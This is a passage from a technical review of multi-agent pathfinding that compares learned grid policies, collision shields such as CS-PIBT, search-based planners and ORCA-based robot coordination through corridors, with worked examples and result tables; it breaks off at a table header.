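The average length can also rise just because more runs fail. In the maze experiments without communication, removing the map features raised the average from 369 to 439 steps. Without the failed runs, which count as 512 steps each, the average was about 214 steps with the features and 202 without them, so the increase comes entirely from additional failures.

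### Separating reliability from team size

*PRIMAL3* also compares its method with HMAGAT in much larger teams. The maps grow with the team, so obstacles always cover about 20% of the map and agents occupy about a quarter of the free cells. HMAGAT's success rate falls from 83.5% with 1,000 agents to 25% with 10,000. PRIMAL3's success rate stays between 95% and 99%, and is 95% with 10,000 agents.

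HMAGAT appears to break down in large teams, but its agents are about as reliable as before. Taking the logarithm of (1 − e)^N, the success rate of N agents that each fail independently with a small probability e, gives

−ln(success rate) ≈ N × e,

so dividing by N gives the failure rate per agent. For HMAGAT, −ln(0.835) is 0.18 with 1,000 agents and −ln(0.25) is 1.39 with 10,000. That is 1.8 failures per 10,000 agents in the smaller team and 1.4 in the larger. If the rate had stayed at 1.8, only 16% of the largest runs would have succeeded.

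The same calculation for PRIMAL3's mazes gives a very different picture:

| Method and map | Agents | Success rate | −ln(success rate) | Failures per 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMAGAT, random obstacles | 1,000 | 83.5% | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| HMAGAT, random obstacles | 10,000 | 25% | 1.39 | 1.4 |
| PRIMAL3, random obstacles | 10,000 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| PRIMAL3, mazes | 32 | 97.5% | 0.03 | 8 |
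| PRIMAL3, mazes | 64 | 93.5% | 0.07 | 11 |
| PRIMAL3, mazes | 128 | About 50% | 0.69 | 54 |

The mazes stay the same size, so larger teams are more crowded. If PRIMAL3's agents had been as reliable in teams of 128 as in teams of 64, the success rate would have been 87%. It was about 50% because the failure rate per agent rose fivefold. This shows that crowding makes each agent less reliable, whereas HMAGAT's decline in the scaling test is expected from the larger number of agents alone.

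Agents that block each other fail together, so the last column is better read as the rate of separate incidents, each of which may involve several agents. PRIMAL3's rate of 0.05 is based on few failed runs and could easily be off by a factor of two, but even double that rate would be far below HMAGAT's.

PRIMAL3 also completed one run with 50,000 agents and one with 100,000. At the rate measured with 10,000 agents, a run with 100,000 would succeed about 60% of the time, so a single success is weak evidence of reliability at that size. These runs had the same obstacle density as the scaling test, so their maps were much more open than a maze.

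Vyaltsev and colleagues ran the smaller DMM in actual mazes with 1,048,576 agents, and all four runs succeeded, taking between 16,345 and 29,508 steps. PIBT without a learned policy left about 11% of agents off their goals at the limit of 32,768 steps. With a limit of 25,000 steps, DMM's slowest run would have counted as a failure, even though all its agents could reach their goals with more time.

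## Adding a collision check or a search to a learned policy

Most learned policies for grids use a collision shield, a rule that corrects the proposed actions before the agents carry them out. The same trained network can fail every run with one shield and solve most runs with another. Some methods also use the policy inside a joint planner's search.

### Turning collisions into waits

The simplest shield replaces every colliding action with a wait. *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* (Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls it the naive shield. The shield simulates the chosen moves, stops every agent that would collide, and checks again, because a stopped agent may block the one behind it.

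Suppose A is in cell 2 of the five-cell corridor, heading east. B is in cell 4 and C is behind it in cell 5, both heading west. All three choose "forward". A and B would meet in cell 3, so the shield stops them both. C would then run into B in cell 4, so the second check stops C as well. Nothing has changed by the next step, so a policy without memory that always takes its most probable action chooses the same three moves again, and the agents are in deadlock.

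Agents that draw their actions at random can get out, but slowly. Without C, if A and B each try to go forward with probability 0.9 and back with 0.1, then in 81% of steps both try to go forward and the shield blocks them. In 18%, one advances and the other retreats, which shifts the pair by one cell. The pair needs nine such shifts on average before one agent is out of the corridor, which takes about 50 steps. In a corridor of 21 cells, getting out takes about 670 steps, more than the 512 that the policies had in *PRIMAL3*'s mazes.

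### Letting one agent push another

Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues propose CS-PIBT, a shield that uses PIBT to choose compatible actions. PIBT normally ranks an agent's moves by distance to the goal, but CS-PIBT derives the ranking from the policy's probabilities.

In the next example, A is in cell 3, B in cell 4 and C in cell 5, and A has the highest priority.

| Agent | Cell | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
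|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | East | Wait | West |
| B | 4 | West | Wait | East |
| C | 5 | West | Wait | East |

1. A takes cell 4. B is there and hasn't chosen yet, so it inherits A's priority and has to choose immediately.
2. B can't go west, because it would swap places with A, and it can't wait in the cell that A has taken. Its third choice is cell 5, so C has to choose next.
3. C can't go to cell 4, which A has taken, or stay in cell 5, which B has taken. It takes cell 6, the east mouth, which is free.
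4. C's move makes B's possible, and B's makes A's possible. All three move one cell east.

The naive shield would have stopped all three. If cell 6 held an agent that had already chosen to stay, C would have nowhere to go. C would then block B, and B would block A, which would try its second choice and wait.

B and C both end up with their third choice, so the shield needs each agent to rank all of its actions. Veerapaneni and colleagues found that sorting the actions by probability often led to livelocks in which two agents alternated between the same few positions. Drawing the order at random, so that more probable actions tend to come first, worked much better in large teams.

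### How much the shield contributes

The first tests used MAGAT, an existing policy trained by imitation in which neighbouring agents exchange messages, and a much smaller network without communication. The map was a 32 by 32 grid with obstacles on a tenth of the cells. Success is the share of runs that a method solved. A dash means the method had already failed every run with a smaller team.

| Method | 50 agents | 100 agents | 200 agents | 300 agents |
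|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGAT, naive shield | 90% | 42% | 0% | – |
| MAGAT, CS-PIBT | 100% | 97% | 59% | 0% |
| Small network, naive shield | 0% | – | – | – |
| Small network, CS-PIBT | 92% | 88% | 59% | 0% |
| PIBT alone | 98% | 98% | 83% | 55% |
| LaCAM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows use the same network, so the whole improvement comes from the shield. With 200 agents, a slow Python version of the shield took only about 3 milliseconds per step, roughly 3% of the running time.

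But PIBT alone, which uses no learning, does better than either network with 200 or 300 agents. In the largest teams, replacing its distance ranking with a learned one made the results worse. The comparison is not exact, because MAGAT had a step limit and the other methods had a 60-second limit, but this difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 55 points.

In *Work Smarter Not Harder*, Veerapaneni, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) originally planned to show what large-scale imitation could do. They collected over 700,000 training examples from a joint planner, each with the positions and actions of a whole team. With a naive shield, the policy trained on them did poorly on most maps. With CS-PIBT, a version trained for four minutes on about a hundredth of the data had much the same success rate as the full one. The smaller version also far outperformed EPH, a more elaborate policy that takes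 20 hours to train. On most of the maps, EPH failed even with the smallest teams.

Part of that lead may come from the test conditions. EPH had trained only on maps with random obstacles, and it resolves conflicts with its own rule, in which lower-priority agents resample their actions. A comparison against an EPH policy with CS-PIBT would have been fairer.

The more important comparison is again with PIBT, which did about as well as the new policy and found shorter paths. This is less surprising given that the network's input marks each action that brings the agent closer to its goal. With the shield, a network that merely copied these markers would behave exactly like PIBT. Veerapaneni and colleagues therefore recommend that every study using such a shield also report results for greedy movement with the same shield. Without that baseline, a high success rate doesn't show that the network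 has learned any coordination.

Better networks do add something. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* tests several policies on 3,456 problems in warehouses, rooms and mazes with up to 160 agents:

| Policy | Solved with CS-PIBT | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| MAGAT+, an improved MAGAT | 92.3% | 62.7% |
| MAPF-GPT, 6 million parameters | 92.2% | 50.1% |
| MAGAT+ without its attention mechanism | 38.9% | not reported |
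| The policy from *Work Smarter Not Harder* | 36.0% | not reported |

All four policies use the same shield in the middle column, so the gap between 36% and 92% must come from the networks. The comparison doesn't include PIBT alone, but the last policy's result probably gives a rough idea of how it would perform.

Learned rankings may also be useful where exact distances are unavailable. In their first study, Veerapaneni and colleagues multiplied each cell's distance to the goal by a random factor. With errors of up to 10%, PIBT failed completely and LaCAM's solutions became extremely long. Neighbouring cells differ by only one step in true distance, so at 30 steps from the goal, an error of up to three steps can easily reverse their order. MAGAT doesn't use these distances and was unaffected. A robot with an incomplete map could lack exact distances, but a warehouse robot normally has them.

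### Safe steps without progress

CS-PIBT prevents collisions one step at a time, but it doesn't guarantee that any agent reaches its goal. The most common failure in *Work Smarter Not Harder* was an agent resting on its goal in another agent's way. The blocked agent often jittered back and forth. The first agent had caused the problem by entering its goal cell too soon instead of waiting out of the way. Giving the network the locations of other agents' goals did not help, and neither did training it further on situations from its own runs. The other main failure was congestion at bottlenecks.

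*PRIMAL3* identifies two faults in how some methods use PIBT as a shield. One is that they may restart PIBT at every step, which erases the record of which agent had priority. In the corridor, A then pushes B back at one step and B may push A back at the next, as can happen when the agents randomly choose who must back up in every round.

The other fault is to give the shield only the action that each agent chose. Suppose A has pushed B back to the east mouth, and B must move either to the side cell or to A's dead-end goal cell, where it would block A. The policy may strongly prefer the side cell, but if the shield has received only "west" from B, it has to pick between the two cells at random or by some other rule.

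CS-PIBT as originally described has neither fault, since it receives all the probabilities and uses PIBT's own priorities, which carry over. *PRIMAL3* also keeps the probabilities, with the chosen action always ranked first, but it calculates priorities differently:

priority = w₁ · waiting time + w₂ · learned score + w₃ · (distance to goal / number of free cells)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are fixed. The network outputs the learned score, which can indicate which agent should go first. The waiting time is the number of steps since the agent was last on its goal, or since the start.

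Under that definition, all agents that haven't yet arrived have the same waiting time, because they start together. This is true even if one has moved freely and another has stood at a corridor for 50 steps, so when two agents meet on the way, their priority depends on the other two terms. The waiting time does give unfinished agents priority over those resting on their goals, which addresses the most common failure in *Work Smarter Not Harder*.

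The distance term can cause a livelock. For example, A might be in cell 3, four steps from its goal, and B in cell 4, five steps from its goal. If their learned scores are equal, B has priority because it is further from its goal. B advances and pushes A back, so A is now five steps away and B is four. A then has priority and pushes B back, and the cycle repeats. A small but steady difference in the learned scores prevents this. Reversing the sign of the distance term, an option that *PRIMAL3* mentions, would also prevent it, because an agent would then raise its own priority by advancing.

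In mazes with 64 agents, all agents arrived in 93.5% of runs with the new shield and in 88.0% with the original PIBT shield. The real gain may be smaller, because the 93.5% is from the best of many settings, and the original shield's 88.0% is within the range of most of the other settings tested with the new shield. The test also changes the priorities and the action ranking together, so it's unclear which of them helped. There is no result for greedy movement with either shield.

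Another way to give a one-step planner a memory is to penalise situations in which agents have been stuck. Veerapaneni's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Multi-Agent Motion Planning using Local Policies* (2026), develops planners that do this and are guaranteed not to deadlock permanently. One of them looks only one step ahead but solves small congested problems on which planners with longer horizons fail.

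### A shield for robots that need to brake

PIBT relies on waiting as a fallback, but a robot travelling at speed can't simply wait. *GAMBIT* (Jain, Moldagalieva and colleagues, 2026) replaces the wait with a braking manoeuvre.

In the two-dimensional tests, each robot chooses every tenth of a second between full acceleration in one of eight directions and no acceleration. The shield accepts a choice only if the robot could then brake to a stop without touching an obstacle or crossing another robot's braking path. If the choice interferes with the braking path of a robot that hasn't chosen yet, that robot has to choose next, as in PIBT. A robot with no acceptable choice follows the braking path it kept from the previous step.

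For example, two robots with a radius of 25 centimetres approach each other head-on, each moving at 1 metre per second. Each can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 centimetres to stop. The shield therefore makes both robots brake, or one give way, before their centres are 1 metre apart. Jain and colleagues prove that shielded robots never collide if they start at rest without overlapping and move exactly as the model predicts.

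This also simplifies training. The policy first imitates a joint planner on problems with four robots, then improves by reinforcement learning. The reward doesn't penalize collisions, so the policy isn't discouraged from entering narrow gaps, as it could be with a collision penalty. The policy is penalized when the shield has to override its choice.

In tests with 4 to 32 robots, GAMBIT had the best overall results against several joint planners and reactive methods. Jain and colleagues also tested the baseline that *Work Smarter Not Harder* calls for, greedy movement behind the same shield. This baseline solved fewer problems than GAMBIT. Results were also much worse when they removed the shield and trained with a collision penalty instead, so both the learning and the shield contribute in this case.

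None of the failures that Jain and colleagues observed came from collisions. Most appeared to be livelocks near obstacles, where a robot repeated the same actions without making progress. Some of these robots had to pass through a gap that the safety margins effectively closed, and others had to go around an obstacle to reach a goal on the far side. Jain and colleagues base this on watching runs and give no counts. The pattern makes sense because the shield rules out contact but does not make a robot take a detour.

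### A policy inside LaCAM

A livelock is easier to fix during a search than once the agents are moving, because a search can return to an earlier configuration and try different moves. LaCAM already uses PIBT to generate each new configuration, so a learned policy can supply PIBT's move rankings in LaCAM too.

The first attempts were disappointing. Veerapaneni and colleagues put MAGAT into LaCAM, and the combination solved none of the 300-agent problems that LaCAM solved on its own. LaCAM's guarantee of finding a solution still held, but bad rankings can make the search far too slow for the guarantee to help. Using MAGAT only to break ties between moves with equally short remaining paths worked better. With 200 agents, the average path fell from 34.7 to 30.1 steps on problems that all the compared methods solved, but the success rate fell from 100% to 80%.

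*Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* presents a more successful combination, LaGAT, which uses the MAGAT+ network. The network is trained first on 21,000 general problems, then for four to eight hours on 1,000 problems from the map where it will be used. It always ranks actions by probability because drawing them at random would produce longer paths.

Fixed rankings make livelocks more likely, so LaGAT checks whether an agent away from its goal has returned to a cell it occupied a few steps earlier, with the same agents around it. If so, the search returns to the earlier configuration and ranks that agent's moves by distance instead. An agent that loses the network's guidance at a configuration never regains it there, so these corrections must eventually stop and LaGAT remains complete.

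The network has to be fast because the search calls it for every new configuration. For 128 agents, MAGAT+ takes at most 5 milliseconds per call and the largest MAPF-GPT model takes 280. In a search through 400 configurations, these calls would take at most 2 seconds with MAGAT+ and almost 2 minutes with MAPF-GPT.

LaGAT and LaCAM3 both solved nearly all the test problems. On small, crowded warehouse, room and maze maps, LaGAT took longer to find a first solution, but that solution had a much lower flowtime (the sum of the agents' arrival times). LaGAT's solutions were still better after both methods spent the rest of a 30-second limit improving their paths. On a large, open game map, LaCAM3's first solutions were close to optimal and LaGAT's were slightly worse. Fine-tuning LaGAT for one map also means more training whenever the layout changes, but this matters little in a warehouse with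 fixed shelves.

### Learned repairs to colliding paths

When LNS2 repairs colliding paths, it normally replans the agents in each small group one after another, by prioritised planning. Wang, Duhan and colleagues, in *LNS2+RL* (2025), use a policy trained by reinforcement learning for the early, difficult repairs:

1. The search picks eight agents, the number the policy trained with, and keeps all other paths fixed.
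2. The policy moves the eight agents through a simulation for a limited number of steps.
3. Prioritised planning completes the paths of agents that haven't arrived and replaces paths that are far too long.
4. The search keeps the new paths if they don't increase the number of colliding pairs.

The method also tracks how often the policy leaves fewer colliding pairs than prioritised planning would. If the policy does so in 30% or fewer of the last 20 repairs, the method switches permanently to prioritised planning.

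Step 3 is necessary because a few agents often fail to arrive in an otherwise good repair. In one test on small maps, an average of 7.5 of the eight agents arrived after the first repair, but all eight arrived in 78% of first repairs.

The policy's paths had about 73% fewer collisions than those from prioritised planning, but the number of colliding pairs was only 15% lower at the first repair and 2% higher by the hundredth. Two agents that overlap for 40 steps count as 40 collisions but only one pair, so the policy seems to shorten overlaps more than it removes them. The number of pairs is the more relevant measure because the search has to reduce it to zero. The policy also took 7 to 13 times as long per repair.

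The extended version of *LNS2+RL* (2024) gives full results for crowded maps of 25 by 25 cells. Each setting had 50 problems with a 600-second limit, and failed runs count as 600 seconds in the average time. The last column compares flowtime on the problems each method solved.

| Map | Agents | Solved by LNS2+RL | Solved by LNS2 | Time, LNS2+RL | Time, LNS2 | Flowtime of LNS2+RL against LNS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
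| Maze | 141 | 78% | 74% | 184 s | 218 s | 5% higher |
| Maze | 156 | 44% | 26% | 416 s | 494 s | 1% higher |
| Rooms | 281 | 98% | 36% | 155 s | 468 s | 27% higher |
| Warehouse | 281 | 42% | 26% | 459 s | 526 s | 3% higher |

In rooms, LNS2 still had 19 colliding pairs on average when its time ran out, while LNS2+RL had almost none. This is impressive because the policy had trained only on random obstacles. With the smaller team in mazes, however, LNS2+RL led by just two problems out of 50.

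Wang and colleagues describe the flowtimes of LNS2+RL and LNS2 as comparable, with an average difference of 1%, but that figure comes from small maps with random obstacles. On maps with rooms, agents arrive considerably later with LNS2+RL. Its average includes harder problems that LNS2 failed to solve, but these can't explain much of the difference, because with 250 agents LNS2 solved 90% of the problems and the difference was even larger, at 33%.

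LaCAM solved none of the problems in the table. Wang and colleagues used its original version, which performs poorly in narrow corridors, so this result is weak evidence of how LaCAM3 would perform.

### What the agents have to share

A policy that runs alone on each robot needs no central computer. Every addition in this section requires the agents to share something more:

| Method | Shared information | Central planner |
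|---|---|---|
| Naive shield | Chosen moves of agents that may collide | No |
| CS-PIBT | Priorities and possible moves along a line of blocked agents | No |
| PRIMAL3 | The same, plus the agents' planned paths for its communication graphs | Not for choosing actions |
| GAMBIT | Positions, speeds and braking paths of nearby robots | Not in principle |
| LaGAT | All positions and goals | Yes |
| LNS2+RL | All paths | Yes |

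CS-PIBT needs only local communication, but in a corridor a request can pass through many agents. If A pushes against a queue of 20 agents, its request has to pass through all 20 and the answer has to come back before A can move. At 10 milliseconds per message, these 40 messages take 0.4 seconds of every step. The naive shield also has to repeat its check along the queue, even though it can only stop agents.

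LaGAT and LNS2+RL are fully centralised. Their policies still use local observations, but only so that a search for a large team can use a network trained on small ones. LaGAT must finish its search before the robots move, because deadlocked robots can't jump back to an earlier configuration.

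## Timing the use of passages by moving robots

Robots in continuous space often use optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which corrects their velocities much as a collision shield corrects moves on a grid. Robots that use ORCA rarely touch, but they often get stuck at doorways. Several newer methods therefore add joint planning to decide when each robot should use a passage.

### How ORCA avoids contact and still deadlocks

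At every time step, each robot has a preferred velocity, usually straight towards the next point on its route. ORCA rules out velocities that would lead to a collision with a neighbour within a short time, and the robot takes the remaining velocity closest to its preferred one. The method is reciprocal because all robots follow the same rule, so each makes only part of the correction. Dergachev and Yakovlev (2021), in *Distributed Multi-agent Navigation Based on Reciprocal Collision Avoidance*, note that ORCA is fast to compute and guarantees collision-free movement under mild assumptions.

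Suppose two robots meet head-on in a one-lane corridor with 2 metres between them, and the time horizon is 2 seconds. To avoid colliding within that time, they may close the gap at no more than 1 metre per second, so each may advance at up to 0.5 metres per second. At a gap of 1 metre, each may advance at only 0.25 metres per second. After 10 seconds they are just over a centimetre apart and almost motionless. They avoid a collision but cannot pass each other. Reversing would be safe, but ORCA selects the safe velocity closest to the preferred velocity, and the preferred velocity still points forward.

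### Repairing deadlocks or preventing them

Dergachev and Yakovlev's method resolves deadlocks after they occur. A robot assumes it is in a deadlock when it and a neighbour have both averaged less than 1% of their maximum speed over the last 250 steps. It then exchanges positions and goals with its neighbours and their neighbours. Every robot in the group runs the same joint planner on the same small piece of the map, so they all compute the same plan without a central computer.

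Dergachev and Yakovlev tested this on a map with two halls joined by three passages. With 40 robots, ORCA with individually planned paths (ORCA*) solved none of the 250 problems, while the version with repairs solved 99%. They suspect the remaining failures occur when robots can't reach the starting cells of the repair plan, because only ORCA guides them there.

Repairs also come late. In 250 steps, a robot at full speed could have crossed 25 cells. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-ORCA∗*, present C-ORCA*, which tries to prevent the deadlock instead:

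1. A joint planner computes grid paths for all robots before they set off.
2. The method finds the one-lane corridors on the map and lists which robots will cross each one, and in which direction.
3. It reduces each path to a few waypoints, and the robots travel between them with ORCA.
4. The first robot to enter a corridor blocks it for oncoming robots, which wait outside until the corridor is empty. Robots going the same way may follow, but they enter one at a time.

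The joint plan determines which corridors the robots use but not which robot goes first, because robots may arrive earlier or later than planned. A waiting robot therefore has to let through every robot that follows the first one in, so in continuous traffic it could wait indefinitely.

Waiting robots can block the exit, so C-ORCA* makes them easy to push aside. A waiting robot adopts the preferred velocity of its fastest-moving neighbour or, if it has no neighbours, drifts slowly back to where it began to wait. On a map with two open areas joined by a single one-lane gap, full C-ORCA* solved nearly all problems with up to 200 robots. Without the drifting rule, it did as badly as ORCA*, which failed almost completely beyond 75 robots.

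C-ORCA* can also use repairs as a fallback. With 200 robots, this combination solved nearly all problems on a map with random obstacles, over 80% in a warehouse of narrow aisles and about 60% in a small map of rooms. It needed far fewer repairs than ORCA* did:

| Map | Robots | Repairs per run, ORCA* | Repairs per run, C-ORCA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gap | 75 | 5.7 | 0.1 |
| Random obstacles | 200 | 651 | 4.5 |
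| Warehouse | 75 | 1,309 | 2.9 |
| Warehouse | 200 | 1,513 | 365 |

Wu and colleagues write that repairs became up to three to four orders of magnitude rarer, but their counts support about three. Even with prevention, the most crowded warehouse still had hundreds of deadlocks per run.

On problems that both methods solved, C-ORCA* had the lower flowtime, especially in the warehouse and at the single gap. The size of the reduction is unclear because Wu and colleagues describe the flowtime only as "50% or more" of the older method's. In their plots, which include every problem each method solved, C-ORCA* with repairs sometimes appears slower because it also solved harder problems.

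A fixed ranking of the robots can also set the order in which they pass. In *PECMAN*, Fang, Roy and Gupta (2026) make the highest-ranked robot "king" until it reaches its goal. The king drives through the corridor, and the others get out of its way or back up when it pushes them, much as in PIBT. Six robots entering an 8-metre corridor from both ends got through in every trial. Fang and colleagues don't report the number of trials, and they didn't test ORCA in the same corridor.

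### When a robot is late

A joint plan sets who crosses a passage and when, but real robots slip, brake and lose radio contact. One remedy is to build spare time into the plan. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (2026) points out that such plans become more cautious as they allow for longer delays, and that they still can't handle an occasional very long one.

Another remedy is to keep the planned order but drop the times. If robot A was due to cross before robot B, B waits until A has passed, however late A is. This prevents collisions and deadlocks, but a delay to A also delays B, which may then hold up other robots.

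*BTPG-max* (Su, Veerapaneni and Li, 2025) lets the robot that arrives first go first wherever changing the planned order can't cause a deadlock. In a corridor, the order has to change for all cells at once. Suppose robots A and B enter from opposite ends, and A is planned to go first. If B gained priority only at its own end, the two would meet inside and block each other.

In the simulations, a tenth of the robots were prone to repeated delays of five steps. With the largest teams, flexible ordering removed an average of 9% to 40% of the delay that spread between robots, depending on the map. These figures exclude the original five-step stops. In the warehouse, it removed 16%, while an older version of the method removed 18% despite finding fewer than a fifth as many places where the order could change. Su and colleagues think this is because the older version concentrates on places late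 in the robots' paths, where delays have had time to build up.

The passing order can also be improved before any robot is late. Grid plans usually ignore the time robots need to turn and accelerate. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution*, trained a network to predict real completion times and used it to choose both paths and passing orders. With seven small robots, this reduced total travel time by 15.3% on an open floor but by only 6.8% on a floor with narrow passages. Yan and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the passages, which leave fewer possible orders and fewer alternative routes.

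### A soft schedule for passages

In *Passage-Focused Soft Coordination for Hierarchical Multi-Robot Navigation in Bottleneck Environments*, Dong, Dergachev and colleagues (2026) combine a joint plan for the passages with a local controller that may depart from it. The planner handles robots one at a time in a fixed order, as prioritised planning does, but earlier robots' paths add a penalty for using a passage instead of closing it.

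For each robot, the planner first chooses a route without any times:

route cost = length + penalty for passages that earlier robots use.

The penalty depends on the passage's width and on whether the earlier robots travel in the same or the opposite direction. A robot may therefore take a longer route to avoid a narrow doorway with oncoming traffic.

The planner then sets the times along that route. It minimises

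travel time + λ · Σ (κ / w),

where the sum runs over the passages, κ is the number of earlier robots due in the passage at the same time, w is the passage's width and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The width is measured for the robot's centre, so a corridor 0.45 metres wide has w = 0.25 for a robot with a radius of 0.1.

Suppose λ is 1 and two robots are due in that corridor. The penalty for entering with them is 2/0.25 = 8, equivalent to 8 seconds of travel. The new robot plans to wait if the corridor will be free within 8 seconds, and otherwise to enter anyway. In a corridor twice as wide, the penalty would be under 3. The second formula doesn't include direction, so the penalty is the same for following another robot as for meeting one head-on.

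Because these plans can overlap, the local controller has to prevent collisions. Every tenth of a second, it simulates 1,500 random variations of the robot's next 15 control steps, then rates and combines them, giving more weight to the better ones. It also uses ORCA's rules to reject unsafe first steps.

While the robot is roughly on time, the same controller steers it toward its scheduled position. If the robot is too early or too late, the controller follows the route without using the scheduled times. When a robot can no longer meet its schedule or stays off its route, the planner computes a new path for that robot alone.

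### Results on 1,200 test cases

Dong and colleagues used four maps, with 50 sets of starts and goals for each of six team sizes from 5 to 30 robots. A run succeeded if all robots reached their goals and stayed there, without colliding, within 2,000 time steps of 0.1 seconds each.

| Method | Rooms | Warehouse | Random obstacles | Crossing corridors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA with shortest paths | 20% | 10.3% | 25.7% | 11% |
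| EECBS, cost within 10% of optimal | 100% | 49.3% | 96.7% | 100% |
| EECBS, cost up to twice optimal | 100% | 82.3% | 100% | 100% |
| DB-LaCAM | 65.3% | 78.3% | 84.7% | 60.3% |
| HAGP, without replanning | 97.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Passage-focused planner | 98.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

EECBS is a faster form of conflict-based search that accepts solutions within a chosen factor of the lowest cost. DB-LaCAM is a version of LaCAM for robots with realistic motion. *Homotopy-aware Multi-agent Navigation via Distributed Model Predictive Control* (2025) introduced HAGP, which also plans the use of passages but uses average speeds to estimate when robots will occupy them. Here, HAGP used the same local controller as the new planner.

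Most failures were unfinished runs. In the crossing corridors, ORCA failed in 89% of runs, but only 1% of runs had a collision. The robots were probably stuck rather than just slow, because at their top speed of 0.2 metres per second they could have travelled about five times the width of the map in 200 seconds.

The corridors were also effectively narrower for some methods than for others. The physical robots are 0.2 metres wide, so two can just pass in a 0.45-metre corridor. The ORCA baseline treated each robot as 0.42 metres wide to allow for numerical errors, which made the corridor a single lane. EECBS also had a single lane, because it placed one robot in each 0.45-metre cell. These results are therefore weaker evidence about true one-lane passages than they appear from the map. EECBS still solved every problem in the crossing corridors, so single-lane traffic there was manageable with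 a joint plan.

The new planner had the lowest average makespan and flowtime on all maps. In the rooms with 30 robots, the best competing flowtime was about 1.6 times as high. Dong and colleagues compared times only on problems that all the included methods solved, and left out any method that succeeded in fewer than half the runs. The averages therefore exclude ORCA and are weak evidence of performance on the hardest problems.

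Some of the lead over EECBS comes from how the EECBS plans were carried out. All robots moved in lockstep, and each step consisted of driving one cell and then turning by up to 90 degrees. At full speed, the drive takes 0.45 seconds and the turn 0.79. A robot going straight had to wait while others turned, so it could take almost three times as long as necessary. HAGP is the fairer comparison because it uses the same controller, and it generally came closest in performance.

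### Measuring congestion in passages

Dong and colleagues also introduce **passage pressure**, which measures how much robots crowd together in passages. If n robots are in a passage, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Passage pressure adds up the pairs in all passages over time:

P = Σ ∫ n(n − 1)/2 dt.

A robot alone in a passage adds nothing to the pressure. Three robots that share a passage for 4 seconds form three pairs, so they add 3 × 4 = 12. Two robots that stand face to face for 100 seconds add 100, although their coordination score would be perfect if they never touched. But pressure also rises when robots drive through in a convoy, which may be the quickest way to get them across, so pressure is best read together with arrival times.

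Dong and colleagues calculated passage pressure for both the planned paths and the robots' actual movements in an ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to measure what they contribute. On 20 random maps, 32 robots started around the edge and had to change places. All versions used the same local controller and planned only once, so differences between them must come from the joint plan. The table shows medians.

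| Version | Makespan | Flowtime | Planned pressure | Actual pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 35.4 s | 732 s | 363 | 481 |
| Route penalty only | 41.8 s | 801 s | 442 | 632 |
| Timing penalty only | 37.5 s | 829 s | 301 | 616 |
| Neither penalty | 44.4 s | 879 s | 534 | 749 |

Without either penalty, makespan is 25% higher, flowtime 20% higher and actual pressure 56% higher. These increases are more direct evidence of coordination than a low collision count, because the controller's collision avoidance is the same in every row.

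The timing penalty alone produces the least crowded plan, but the actual pressure is twice what was planned because robots that drift off schedule end up in the same passages. Spreading robots over different routes still helps when they are late, so with both penalties the actual pressure exceeds the plan by only a third.

The exact percentages are uncertain because results vary widely between maps. The middle half of the full planner's makespans covers a range of 17 seconds, while the top and bottom rows differ by 9 seconds.

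### Following the schedule too closely

In a separate test, Dong and colleagues examined what happens when robots keep strictly to their planned times. Fourteen robots had to pass through one narrow corridor, and each version of the controller ran 500 times with different random numbers.

| What the robots follow | Makespan | Flowtime |
|---|---|---|
| Planned times only | 569 steps | 6,308 steps |
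| Route only | 201 steps | 1,774 steps |
| Times when roughly on schedule, otherwise the route | 191 steps | 1,728 steps |

Robots took three times as long with strict timing as with the adaptive version. The planner had allowed a lot of time for this corridor, so robots could easily get ahead of schedule. Those that did tried to go back and got in the way of robots that were on time. Late robots headed straight for where they should already have been, and some got stuck at corners.

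Ignoring the scheduled times worked almost as well as the adaptive version. The 5% difference in makespan over 500 runs is small, though probably real. The test is therefore stronger evidence for letting robots depart from the schedule than for having a schedule.

In the 32-robot scenarios, replanning individual robots on the way cut the spread in makespan between maps by almost half, but the median rose slightly, from 35.4 to 36.2 seconds.

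Eight real robots completed all 17 trials without a collision, ten of them on a floor with four rooms and five doorways. A system that fails in one trial out of ten would still pass all 17 about 17% of the time, so establishing reliability would require much longer tests. A single desktop computer did all the planning and control.

### One-way passages

Direction rules avoid head-on meetings without a schedule. These rules can be temporary. In *Dense Multi-Agent Navigation Using Voronoi Cells and Congestion Metric-based Replanning* (2022), a robot approaching a narrow passage uses a shared database to reserve it for its direction of travel. Other robots may enter only if they are going the same way.

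Frequent changes of direction waste capacity because the corridor has to empty each time. By a rule that Li, Harabor and colleagues derived, an oncoming agent leaves a 20-cell corridor 22 steps after the last agent from the other side has left. One agent therefore gets through every 22 steps if single agents take turns, while ten get through every 31 steps if convoys of ten take turns. A permanently one-way corridor can carry one agent per step.

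Permanent direction rules force robots to take a detour when they need to go the other way. *TRACS* (2026) measures these detours in a simulated warehouse of 81 by 125 cells with one-way aisles. They matter most for trips shorter than 20 cells, because going around one block is a large part of the journey. On longer trips, the typical path is only a few percent longer than the shortest one.

*The Study of Highway for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding* penalizes driving against a preferred direction instead of forbidding it. Agents then spent less time standing still. On a small map, throughput fell as the penalty rose. On a larger map it fell much more slowly, and with a moderate penalty it was higher than without the rule.

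### Robots outside the planner's control

A warehouse or shopping centre may also contain people and other companies' robots, which follow neither the plan nor its direction rules. In *Conflict Mitigation in Shared Environments using Flow-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Heuer, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use past trajectories to estimate how fast and in which directions these people and robots usually move at each place. Their planner then adds a penalty of up to one extra step to a move against this flow, with a larger penalty where traffic is heavy. The planner never observes the current positions of these people and robots.

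A conflict in these tests is any moment at which a controlled robot and an outsider would overlap. The table shows conflicts per step when outsiders travelled between fixed areas of the map:

| Map | Ordinary planner | Flow-aware planner | Change |
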